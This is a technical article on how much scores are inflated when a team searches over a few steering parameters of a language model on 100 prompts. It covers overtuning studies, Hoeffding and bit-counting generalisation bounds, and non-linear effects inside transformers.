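Suppose the team's 200 scores average 60%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points (a variance of about 53). The winner scored 40%, which is 20 points better than the average. If the trials were independent, luck would contribute a variance of 24, or 45% of the total, and the winner's true rate would be about 49%. With a correlation of 0.8, luck would contribute only 4.8, or 9% of the total, and the true rate would be about 42%. The team can estimate both variances from its records of which configuration failed on which prompt. The estimate of the true rate is rough because the true rates may not follow a bell curve and the formula assumes that earlier scores did not influence the choice of later configurations.

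Public leaderboards with about as many tasks as the team has prompts provide real examples of this inflation. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much a leaderboard's top score is inflated. They repeatedly resample the tasks, rank the models again, and record how far each new winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full set. They then scale the result to the full number of tasks.

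| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.2 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.1 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.9 |

The benchmarks with 81 models show no more inflation than Tau2 Retail with seven, so the number of models alone is a poor predictor of inflation. On Tau2 Telecom, the winner was clearly ahead and close to a perfect score, so luck could have inflated its result only slightly.

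To test the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on a random half of the tasks and re-scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. They caution that the method can overcorrect when real differences are about as large as the noise, and that it doesn't cover submissions adapted to earlier scores. The second caveat applies to the team's adaptive search.

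### Inflated scores and wrong choices

A search can still choose the best configuration when its score is inflated. If every configuration scored seven points too high, the top-scoring one would still be the best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) separates the problem of an inflated score from that of choosing the wrong configuration. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training algorithm, and a search over them has the same structure as a search over intervention parameters.

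Let $\theta^*_t$ be the configuration with the best tuning score after $t$ trials, $\hat S$ its failure rate on the tuning prompts and $S$ its expected rate on new prompts from the same source. The generalisation gap, which Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting, is

$$\text{gap}_t = S(\theta^*_t) - \hat S(\theta^*_t)$$

Overtuning compares the current leader with the earlier leaders, using only their true rates:

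$$\text{overtuning}_t = S(\theta^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} S(\theta^*_s)$$

Suppose four configurations took the lead in the course of the team's search, and ignore the drift penalty for simplicity:

| Trial at which it took the lead | Rate on the tuning prompts | Rate on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 58% |
| 23 | 48% | 51% |
| 90 | 43% | 45% |
| 164 | 40% | 47% |

The search ends with a gap of 7 points and overtuning of 2 points. The overtuning occurs because the leader from trial 90 had a better true rate than the final leader. If the trial-90 configuration's true rate had been 49%, the gap would still be 7 points but the overtuning would be zero. Schneider and colleagues prove that overtuning can't occur unless at least one leader has a non-zero gap, while a gap can easily occur without overtuning.

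They also define relative overtuning, which divides the loss by the largest true improvement over the first configuration that any leader achieved:

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{S(\theta^*_1) - \min_{s \le t} S(\theta^*_s)}$$

In the example this is 2/13, or 15%. At 100%, the search has lost all the improvement it made. Above 100%, which Schneider and colleagues call severe, the final configuration is worse than the starting one.

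Trying more configurations can be worthwhile even if it causes some overtuning. Someone who tries only one can't overtune, but will usually end up with a worse configuration than someone who tries 200 and overtunes slightly.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines what a team needs to know before it deploys a tuned system: the average performance on fresh data if the same search were run again and its winner deployed. Neither of the earlier measures quite captures this, and the best score from one search is a biased estimate of it.

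### How often searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that include both a validation score, used to choose a configuration, and a score on separate test data. All the runs in their main analysis either used random search or covered a complete grid of configurations, from which they could simulate a random search.

| Collection | What the runs tuned | Configurations per run |
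|---|---|---|
| FCNet | small neural networks on 4 regression datasets | 62,208 |
| LCBench | neural networks on 35 classification datasets | 2,000 |
| WDTB | tree-based and neural models on 45 datasets | about 400 |
| TabZilla | many kinds of model on 176 classification datasets | about 29 |
| TabRepo | several kinds of model on 175 datasets | at least 30 |
| Reshuffling | 4 kinds of model on 10 yes-or-no classification tasks | 500 |
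| PD1 | larger neural networks on 18 tasks | at least 1,300 |

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 10% in about 70% of runs and below 100% in about 90%. In the remaining 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning the search finished with a configuration worse than its first.

These percentages leave out about 38.5% of all runs. Relative overtuning is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so Schneider and colleagues excluded runs in which no leader improved on the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001 (0.1 percentage points for accuracy). If none of the excluded runs ended worse than it began, the severe cases would make up about 6% of all runs. But there was almost nothing to gain from tuning in the excluded runs, so some of them probably did end slightly worse, and the true share could be higher or lower than 10%.

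The amount of overtuning also varied widely between collections. FCNet showed almost none, while in TabRepo and the reshuffling data more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely. A newer experiment in *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) looks more like FCNet. Validation and test results improved together with only a small gap, and none of the methods overfitted enough to need early stopping.

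The reshuffling data show best what causes overtuning, because its creators varied the conditions systematically. They combined four learning algorithms, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of validating, and repeated every combination ten times on each of ten datasets, for 14,400 random searches. Schneider and colleagues fitted regression models to the results:

- **Data size.** With 5,000 observations instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning were about half as high, and it was milder where it occurred.
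- **Validation method.** A single holdout, which sets aside one fixed fifth of the data for validation, did worst. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which score every observation several times with models that didn't train on it, reduced the odds by about 38%.
- **Metric.** Overtuning was somewhat more frequent with log loss, which grades the predicted probabilities, than with accuracy, which only counts right and wrong answers. But where it occurred it was only about half as large. With ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, the odds were twice as high as with accuracy, though the typical size was again smaller.
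- **Learning algorithm.** Elastic Net, a linear model, overtuned least. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.
- **Number of trials.** Overtuning became more likely as the search went on, but the increase levelled off well before the 500th trial.

Search methods were compared in shorter runs of 250 trials scored by ROC AUC. Two forms of Bayesian optimisation, HEBO and SMAC3, overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. SMAC3 also increased the generalisation gap by about 0.4 points, and HEBO by a statistically uncertain 0.2. Adaptive search therefore inflated the scores slightly more than random search did.

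Schneider and colleagues also suggest that HEBO finds configurations that generalise better, because its winner came closer to the best configuration tried in the same run. This is weaker evidence than it appears because, as they explain in their appendix, searches that try different configurations should be compared on the final test score, not on how close each winner came to the best in its own run.

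### The closest match to one hundred tuning prompts

Each search in the reshuffling data held out a fifth of 500 observations and chose its winner on those 100 validation examples, which is similar in this respect to the team's situation. For Elastic Net scored on accuracy, the fitted gap after 500 random trials was 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4.

| Learning algorithm | Fitted gap (points) | Fitted loss against the best configuration tried (points) |
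|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| XGBoost | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Funnel-shaped neural network | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| CatBoost | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The right-hand column compares the winner with every configuration in the run, including those that never took the lead, so it is a stricter measure than overtuning. Even so, the loss from choosing wrongly was less than half the inflation of the score. With 5,000 observations, which gave 1,000 validation examples, the fitted gap for Elastic Net fell to about half a point.

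A 3-point gap is much smaller than 500 independent trials would produce. If the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error on 100 examples would be 4 points, and the best of 500 independent and equally good configurations would score roughly 11 points above its true accuracy. A 3-point gap is about what the best of two or three such configurations would produce. The gap must be smaller partly because the trials were correlated and some configurations were really better than others, as in the calculations above.

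The way test performance was measured also affected the gap. After each search, a new model was trained with the winning configuration on all 500 observations, whereas the validated model had been trained on only 400. Extra training data usually improves a model, so the measured gap probably understates the selection bias.

The 3-point gap may well not apply to steering. The models behind that figure learn from tables of data, and each trial trains a new one, whereas a steering trial changes how an already trained model runs. The regression also adds up the effects of algorithm, metric, data size and validation method without allowing for interactions, so its figure for any one combination is approximate. The gap grows with the flexibility of the learning algorithm, and how flexible a five-parameter change to a transformer is remains an open question. As a first guess for the team, a gap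 of a few points is better supported than zero or 14.

### What reduces the problem

Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation worked best in the reshuffling data, and both make the validation score less noisy. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, had already argued that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a score used for selection. A score that overrates every configuration by five points still ranks them correctly, but when a score is right on average and noisy, the search can pick a configuration that scored well by chance.

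According to Schneider and colleagues, Cawley and Talbot demonstrated the problem on synthetic data, where validation performance kept improving while test performance got worse. Their evidence from real data was more limited and came mainly from kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples. There, a more flexible version with more settings to tune could perform better than a less flexible one on validation data but worse on test data.

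Cross-validation helps when each trial trains a model, because it lets every observation be used for both training and validation. It wouldn't help the team in that way, because the team has already derived its vector and can use all 100 prompts in every trial. To reduce the noise, the team needs more prompts or several answers per prompt.

Schneider and colleagues also ran HEBO with a rule that stops the search early, once the likely remaining improvement is small compared with the noise in the validation score. Stopping early reduced the odds of overtuning by about 40%. However, the final configuration did worse on test data almost as often as it did better, partly because some searches stopped before finding a good configuration.

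Reshuffling draws a new training-validation split for every configuration. Across all conditions, it slightly increased overtuning. With a single holdout and ROC AUC as the metric, it reduced the odds of overtuning and brought the selected configuration 0.6 points closer to the best one tried, but it also increased the generalisation gap by 5.5 points.

When all configurations share one validation set, a whole group of similar configurations can benefit from examples that happen to suit them. Drawing a new set for each trial removes this shared advantage, so the choice improves. But it also makes the trials' chance errors largely independent, which inflates the best score further. If the team drew a different hundred prompts from its pool for every trial, it might choose better, but it would have even less reason to report the winning score.

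Another option is to choose the configuration with the best score predicted by the search's statistical model, which smooths over neighbouring trials, instead of the one with the best raw score. Schneider and colleagues could not test this on their data. They report that Lévesque (2018) found it helpful when tuning support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on 118 datasets. Lévesque also tried reserving data for choosing among the finalists, but this made the results worse because it left less data for the search.

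### Why heavily reused benchmarks held up

Some of the best-known studies of test-set reuse seem to contradict this. Kaggle runs machine-learning competitions in which entrants can repeatedly score their models on a public test set before a final ranking on hidden data. According to Schneider and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) analysed many of these competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public scores.

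Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by imitating how the originals were made. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet. The ranking of the models barely changed, although models that led by luck should have lost their lead if years of reusing the original test sets had caused the drop. The drop seems to come mostly from a distribution shift between the old and new images.

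Test set size explains much of the apparent conflict. Researchers usually report ImageNet results on 50,000 images, where the standard error is about 22 times smaller than on 100 prompts. If 200 independent models all had a true accuracy of 75%, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on 100 examples and about half a point too high on 50,000. Dividing Elastic Net's 3-point gap by 22 gives 0.13 points, which is too small to notice next to a drop of 11.

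The models on these benchmarks also resemble one another, and progress over the years was much larger than the noise. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that top-5 accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 17 points between the 2012 model AlexNet and the best models of 2019. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among a model's five best guesses. Worst-case theory allows far more overfitting, but it assumes an analyst who designs each new query to exploit the previous answers.

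Results from smaller datasets agree with this account. Schneider and colleagues report that Fabris and Freitas (2019) ran Auto-sklearn, a program that chooses and tunes a model automatically, on 17 datasets. Gaps between validation and test scores were common on the datasets with 1,000 observations or fewer. They also describe an experiment by Schröder and colleagues (2025) that tried to separate the inflation from picking the best score from the inflation caused by a search adapting to earlier scores. Larger validation sets reduced the inflation from picking, but the inflation from adapting could persist.

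## What a small number of parameters does and does not limit

An adaptive search scores only 200 configurations, but it uses earlier scores to choose later ones. With a different hundred prompts, it might have selected a configuration that it never tried this time. A guarantee for the winner therefore has to cover every configuration the search could have chosen. Because there are only five parameters, the team can count these configurations and use the count to prove a considerably weaker version of the claim that five numbers cannot memorise a hundred prompts.

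### Counting configurations

Take one configuration that the team fixed before seeing any scores. Let $S$ be its failure rate on the whole pool and $\hat S$ its rate on $n$ independent prompts. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on how often the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P\bigl(|\hat S - S| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

This holds for any number of prompts and any score between 0 and 1. Unlike the usual 95% interval, it doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

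The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a positive quantity with average $A$ reaches a level $t$ with probability at most $A/t$. Let $X$ be the score on one prompt. Applying the inequality to $e^{\lambda n(\hat S - S)}$ gives, for any positive $\lambda$,

$$P(\hat S - S \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda(X - S)}\bigr]\Bigr)^n$$

A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most $1/4$, and Hoeffding showed that the expectation in the brackets is then at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. With this bound, the right-hand side becomes $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n \varepsilon}$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, which adds the factor of 2.

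To cover $M$ configurations, add up the probabilities. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. So the chance that any of the $M$ scores is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

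$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $M$ configurations simultaneously have a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. The winner is one of them, so the limit applies however the search found it, including when the search uses Bayesian optimisation and penalises drift, as the team's did.

The table gives the limit for $\delta = 0.05$.

| What the search could have chosen | $M$ | Limit with 100 prompts (points) | Limit with 1,000 prompts (points) |
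|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration fixed in advance | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 200 configurations listed in advance | 200 | 21 | 7 |
| Five parameters with 10 levels each | 100,000 | 28 | 9 |
| Five parameters with 20 levels each | 3.2 million | 31 | 10 |
| Ten parameters with 20 levels each | about $10^{13}$ | 41 | 13 |
| Five parameters stored as 16-bit numbers | about $10^{24}$ | 54 | 17 |

The limit depends on the number of configurations, $M$, only through its logarithm. The grid of 3.2 million is 16,000 times as large as the list of 200, but its limit is only ten points higher. If $k$ parameters have $L$ levels each, then $\ln M = k \ln L$, so the limit depends on the precision of the parameters as well as their number. Five parameters at 16-bit precision have a higher limit than ten parameters with 20 levels each. Three of the team's five parameters are already whole numbers, so a coarse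 grid only requires rounding the strength and the rate at which it fades.

The model with the winning modification gave sycophantic answers to 40 of the 100 prompts. With a 31-point limit on the error, its true rate could be as high as 71%, which is worse than the unmodified model's 60%, so the team can't conclude that the modification helped. If the same search had used 1,000 prompts and again found 40%, the true rate would be at most about 50%.

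The 200-configuration row applies if the team lists every configuration before it looks at any score, as in a random search. Listing them in advance lowers the limit by ten points, but the team can no longer concentrate the search on promising settings. Many published searches are small enough to list. Kelkar and colleagues, for example, chose among nine strengths on 150 questions. The limit for that search is 14 points, compared with 11 for a strength fixed in advance.

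The limit depends on three conditions that are easy to overlook. First, the tuning prompts must be independent draws from the pool. If they cover 20 topics with five prompts each, it is safer to treat each topic's average as one observation, which reduces $n$ to 20 and raises the limit for even a single fixed configuration to 30 points. Second, the team must have derived its steering vector from other prompts. Otherwise, the vector's 4,096 numbers belong in the parameter count. Third, the original model must not have seen the tuning prompts in training, since its weights would then already depend on them.

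Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a score can have, which is wasteful when failures are rare. If the winner has no failures at all, the earlier calculation for a clean result does better. The chance that any of $M$ configurations with a true failure rate of $p$ or more gets through all $n$ prompts is at most $M(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{M}\right)^{1/n}$$

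If a configuration produces no failures on 100 prompts, its true failure rate is at most about 3% if it was fixed in advance, 8% if it was the best of 200 listed configurations, and 16% if it could be any point on the grid of 3.2 million. With no failures on 1,000 prompts, the 16% limit falls to 1.8%.

### Counting the answers that reach the search

A search can fit the quirks of its prompts only to the extent that it receives information about them. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to obtain a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Its method, BBoxER, treats the model as a black box and never computes gradients, the slopes that ordinary training uses to adjust weights.

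In the simplest version, an optimiser starts each round by proposing a small random change to the best setting so far. A program applies the proposal to the model, scores the result on the tuning data and returns only whether the score beat the best so far. The optimiser keeps the proposal if it did and discards it otherwise. One variant also doubles the size of the random steps after a success and divides it by $2^{1/4}$ after a failure, so the step size holds steady when one proposal in five succeeds.

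Nothing else about the data reaches the optimiser. Anyone who knew its random seed and the list of $b$ answers could reconstruct the final setting without seeing a single prompt. There are at most $2^b$ such lists, so for a given seed there are at most $2^b$ possible final models. The union bound then applies with $M = 2^b$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If a comparison has $k$ possible outcomes instead of two, it counts as $\log_2 k$ bits instead of one.

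On 100 prompts, this formula allows only six comparisons for a 20-point guarantee at 95% confidence. It allows none for a 10-point guarantee, because the limit is 14 points even for a single fixed configuration. With 1,000 prompts, it allows 110 comparisons for the 20-point guarantee. The number of comparisons allowed grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so the formula is much better suited to large training sets than to the team's 100 prompts.

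Counting configurations works better for the team's own search. The grid has 3.2 million configurations, or 21.6 bits, so after 22 comparisons there are more possible lists of answers than configurations. For a search with 200 comparisons, the BBoxER formula gives a limit of 84 points, while counting configurations gives a limit of 31 points.

The formula also shows how much adaptation raises the limit compared with listing configurations in advance. Choosing the best of 200 listed configurations takes only 7.6 bits, because the data affect just the final choice. Labiad and colleagues also analyse a compromise called bet-and-run, in which several independent searches divide the budget and the best final result is kept. On 100 prompts, the limit is 28 points for one search of eighteen comparisons and 21 points for three separate searches of six comparisons each.

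The guarantee does not cover ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores themselves and not just the outcomes of comparisons. Labiad and colleagues point out that methods receiving a finite number of bits per score might still fit the theory, but they leave this for future work. A rough calculation suggests that this extension wouldn't help here, because a count of failures on 100 prompts has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, so a single trial would exceed what the 20-point guarantee allows.

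### What BBoxER achieved on maths problems

A search that receives so little information might not improve anything. Labiad and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. They tuned between about 4,000 and 266,000 parameters, scored every proposal on the training problems and measured the final model on the test problems. The most thorough experiment tuned all the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and repeated each search with five random seeds. These are the average test accuracies:

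| Model | Unmodified | After 150 trials | After 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.3% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 80.0% | 82.9% | 83.6% |

Some individual runs did better. Three parallel searches, with 300 trials in total, raised the base Llama model's accuracy by 7.1 points by tuning parts of its attention layers. The same modified model gained 5.0 points on GSM+, a set of trickier variants of the GSM8K problems, and lost 0.9 points on SVAMP, a set of simpler ones. The 7.1-point gain may well overstate the method's benefit, since it comes from a single run and the best of many settings. Runs with 450 and 600 trials gained 5.6 points.

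So gains from a few hundred comparisons carry over to new problems, even with far more parameters than the team has. It is harder to tell how much the training scores overstated these gains, because Labiad and colleagues focus on test accuracy rather than its difference from training accuracy.

The guaranteed limit on overfitting is larger than the gains. With 7,473 problems and one bit per trial, the limit at 95% confidence is 8.5 points after 150 trials and 12 points after 300. Labiad and colleagues consider 100 to 150 trials safe on this dataset, but their worked examples require only 50% confidence and assume that the score on one problem has a standard deviation of at most 0.3. For right-or-wrong marks, a standard deviation that low would mean an accuracy of about 90% or more, but the three models started between 55% and 80%.

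In a further experiment, they added 7,500 problems from the harder MATH collection and let the search run for up to 1,200 trials. They report that it eventually overfitted, but the evidence is weak. The Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 84.1% after 900 trials and fell to 82.5% by the end, and the instruction-tuned Llama model lost 0.9 points from its peak. Each model was run only once, and the standard error on 1,319 problems is about one point. The search was also maximising the average over both collections, and the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH rose by a point while its GSM8K accuracy was falling. The base Llama model was still improving on GSM8K when the experiment ended.

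### Counting the bits in the final change

A guarantee can also depend only on the length of the final change's description, however the search found that change. If $C$ bits are enough to specify any change in the family, the family has at most $2^C$ members, and the limit above applies with $C$ in place of $b$.

The union bound also works with descriptions of different lengths. Each configuration $h$ receives its own share $P(h)$ of the failure probability, and $1/P(h)$ replaces $M$ in the formula. The shares must be set before anyone sees scores and must add up to no more than one. Suppose the team gives half the total to the 200 configurations it considers most promising, such as moderate strengths in the middle layers, and half to the rest of the grid. If the winner is one of the 200, its limit is 22 points instead of 31. If it lies elsewhere, the limit still rounds to 31 points, so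 a wrong guess barely raises the limit. In information theory, shares correspond to description lengths in the same way, with a configuration described in $C$ bits receiving a share of about $2^{-C}$.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* shows that a useful model modification can be described in 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with rewards for correct final answers, tuned 13 numbers of 16 bits each and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Tuning 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and tuning a single number raised it by about four points. In a separate run on 8,523 harder problems, tuning 13 numbers raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while tuning all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

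These figures are for the best of seven learning rates at each size, apparently chosen using the same test problems on which accuracy is reported. With more than a thousand problems, choosing this way could inflate the 91% by about a point, which is too little to explain the 15-point gain.

The training method mattered a lot. When the model learned to imitate worked solutions, 13 numbers brought it to only 83%. The paper's explanation is that a reward contains at most one bit per answer, nearly all of it relevant, while a worked solution also contains much incidental wording that the update has to absorb. Even so, the rewards on GSM8K alone could total 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes). A useful limit therefore comes from counting the 208 bits that remained at the end rather than the bits the search received.

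With 7,500 training problems, a 208-bit update of 13 parameters can overfit by at most 10 points, at 95% confidence. That limit is informative because the gain was 15 points. With 100 prompts, the limit is 86 points, which rules out almost nothing. Guaranteeing a 10-point limit for an update of this size requires about 7,400 prompts, so the published result is not evidence that someone could safely tune 13 such parameters on 100 prompts.

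Even the 10-point figure holds only if Qwen had not trained on these problems. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many tuned parameters as Llama models to perform equally well, which is one reason the paper suggests that Qwen may have seen similar examples.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sought useful guarantees of this kind for a model with four billion weights. A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing that matters, for example an accuracy no better than guessing. They first train a "teacher" with a conventional LoRA adapter, which gives it plenty of freedom. A "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text that the student writes. The student has 16 tuned numbers in each of 249 places, or 3,984 in all. They then round each number to one of five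 levels and compress the result, so the complete update takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

The teacher's millions of parameters do not loosen the bound, because the bound depends only on the final student. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without distillation, the guarantee was 15% lower on average.

To deal with the randomness in sampling tokens, Zhu and colleagues draw random noise in advance. The model adds the noise to its scores for the possible next tokens and picks the highest, which reproduces ordinary sampling but makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt and the noise. They can then bound the error from the choice of prompts and the error from the choice of noise separately. If $K$ is the number of answers per prompt, the limit on the gap is

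$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term $2\ln C$ is included because the code must also make the length of each description readable. To save computing time, they measure accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts with 64 answers each, which adds about two points to the limit. The last column of the table is calculated from their formula plus those two points, and it agrees with the 6 to 11 points they report.

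| Task | Training prompts | Size of the update (bits) | Guaranteed accuracy below measured accuracy by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

In all four cases, the guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points higher than the unmodified model's measured accuracy. The 51-point gain is on database queries, where the unmodified model scored 4%. The checker for that task requires a strict output format, so part of the gain may come from learning the format rather than writing better queries.

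These guarantees are uninformative for a hundred prompts, because even the smallest of the four updates, at 3,426 bits, would have a limit of about 345 points on a 100-point scale. They also cover only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. For a different source, Zhu and colleagues need a fresh labelled sample from it. If nobody used that sample to choose the model, the limit no longer depends on the description length and is essentially Hoeffding's for a single configuration.

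They tried ten values for the number of rounding levels and kept the one with the best bound, so they added four bits to every description to account for that choice. Smaller projects can make the same correction. If the team derived its steering vector in five ways and kept the best, it would have to count five times as many possible configurations, which would raise its limit from 31 to 32 points.

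### Large effects from small updates

A modification that takes only a few bits to describe can still change a model's behaviour completely. The number of bits limits how far the tuning score can be from the true score, but not how much the behaviour changes or what else changes with it. For example, a switch between the original model and a completely different one takes a single bit. On 100 prompts, its limit is 15 points, barely more than for no choice at all, yet flipping it can change every answer.

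The 13-parameter update removed more than half of the model's errors on GSM8K. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. If so, the 13 parameters select an ability that billions of other weights supply. Five steering parameters could just as easily select something unwanted, so the team needs its drift penalty however few parameters it tunes.

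The 31-point limit has to hold even for a search that finds the luckiest configuration on the whole grid, so it is not a forecast of the actual gap. If all 3.2 million configurations had a true rate of 60% and independent sampling errors, the best of them would look about 25 points better than it really was, so the limit is not especially loose for that extreme case. The team scored only 200 configurations, however, and neighbouring ones share most of their sampling error. The union bound ignores this sharing and adds up the chances of error as if they never overlapped. The closest measured comparison, the tuning runs on tabular data with 100 validation examples, had gaps of 3 to 5 points.

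The union bound gives no limit if the strength can take any real value, because $M$ is then infinite. Rounding the strength makes $M$ finite. A sharper limit would count configurations separately only if they pass different sets of prompts, so strengths of 1.00 and 1.05 would count as one if they always produced the same marks. The number of parameters does not determine how many distinct patterns of marks there are, and some mathematical families with a single parameter can produce every possible pattern. Whether this matters in practice depends on how erratically the marks change as the strength increases.

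## Why non-linear dependencies inside the transformer matter

How erratically the scores change with steering strength depends on what the later layers do with the steering vector. If those layers were linear, doubling the strength would double the effect on every prompt, and the effect of two edits together would be the sum of their separate effects. Neither is true in a transformer, because its layers are non-linear. This is a reason for some caution about scores from a search over such a system, but not for rejecting all of them, as some people do.

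### From a small push to a different answer

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write a transformer as a running sum:

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $z^l$ is a token's activation after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention, and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Layers add to the sum without overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 13 is still part of the sum at the last layer. However, the layers in between compute their outputs as non-linear functions of the sum.

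Attention and MLPs usually work on a normalised copy of the activation. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its typical size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of activations and $G$ a fixed rescaling. A stronger push increases $\sigma$ as well, and the division then shrinks everything, including the push. Suppose the original activation has length 10 and the steering vector has length 1 and points at right angles to it. If the normalised activation has length 1, its two components are as follows:

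| Strength | Component along the steering vector | Component along the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

At low strengths, the effect of steering is nearly proportional to the strength. At higher strengths it levels off, which is called saturation. Raising the strength from 20 to 40 increases the effect by less than a tenth, but roughly halves how much of the original information the next layer receives. This loss of information is probably one reason why very strong steering produces gibberish.

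Attention is also non-linear. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying numbers computed from the current token by numbers computed from the earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If steering changes both sets of numbers, the score includes a term proportional to the square of the steering strength. The weights also respond most to a change in scores when they are near 50%, and least when they are near 0% or 100%. For example, with two tokens and a score difference of 3, the favoured token gets 95% of the weight. Reducing the difference by 3 cuts that to 50%, while increasing it by 3 adds less than five percentage points.

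A typical MLP neuron's output stays near zero until its input passes an approximate threshold, then grows. If the threshold is 0 and the input is −2 on prompt 17 but −0.1 on prompt 41, adding 0.5 to the input activates the neuron only on prompt 41.

The last step, choosing the next token, can turn a small change in the model's scores into a different answer. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. If the logit for "Yes" is 0.3 above the logit for "No" and steering reduces that lead by 0.4, a model that always picks the most probable token switches to "No", and every later token then depends on that word.

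Thresholds also make edits at different layers interact. Suppose that a neuron needs an extra input of 1 to switch on and that edits at layers 10 and 12 each supply 0.6. Neither edit has any effect alone, but together they activate the neuron. If $f(a,b)$ is the effect of both edits on the output, the interaction is

$$I = f(a,b) - f(a,0) - f(0,b)$$

which is zero in a linear system. It can be positive, as in this example, or negative if either edit alone already saturates the response. The team's strength and its number of steered layers probably interact in this way, so tuning one while holding the other fixed could miss the best combination.

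### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can also offset a change made earlier. Researchers discovered this through ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, an average or its output on another prompt. McGrath and colleagues ablated single layers of a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. For the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

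Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, known as self-repair, when they ablated single attention heads on general text. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation alone. If a head in the last layer contributes directly to the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in that contribution when someone ablates the head, then

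$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

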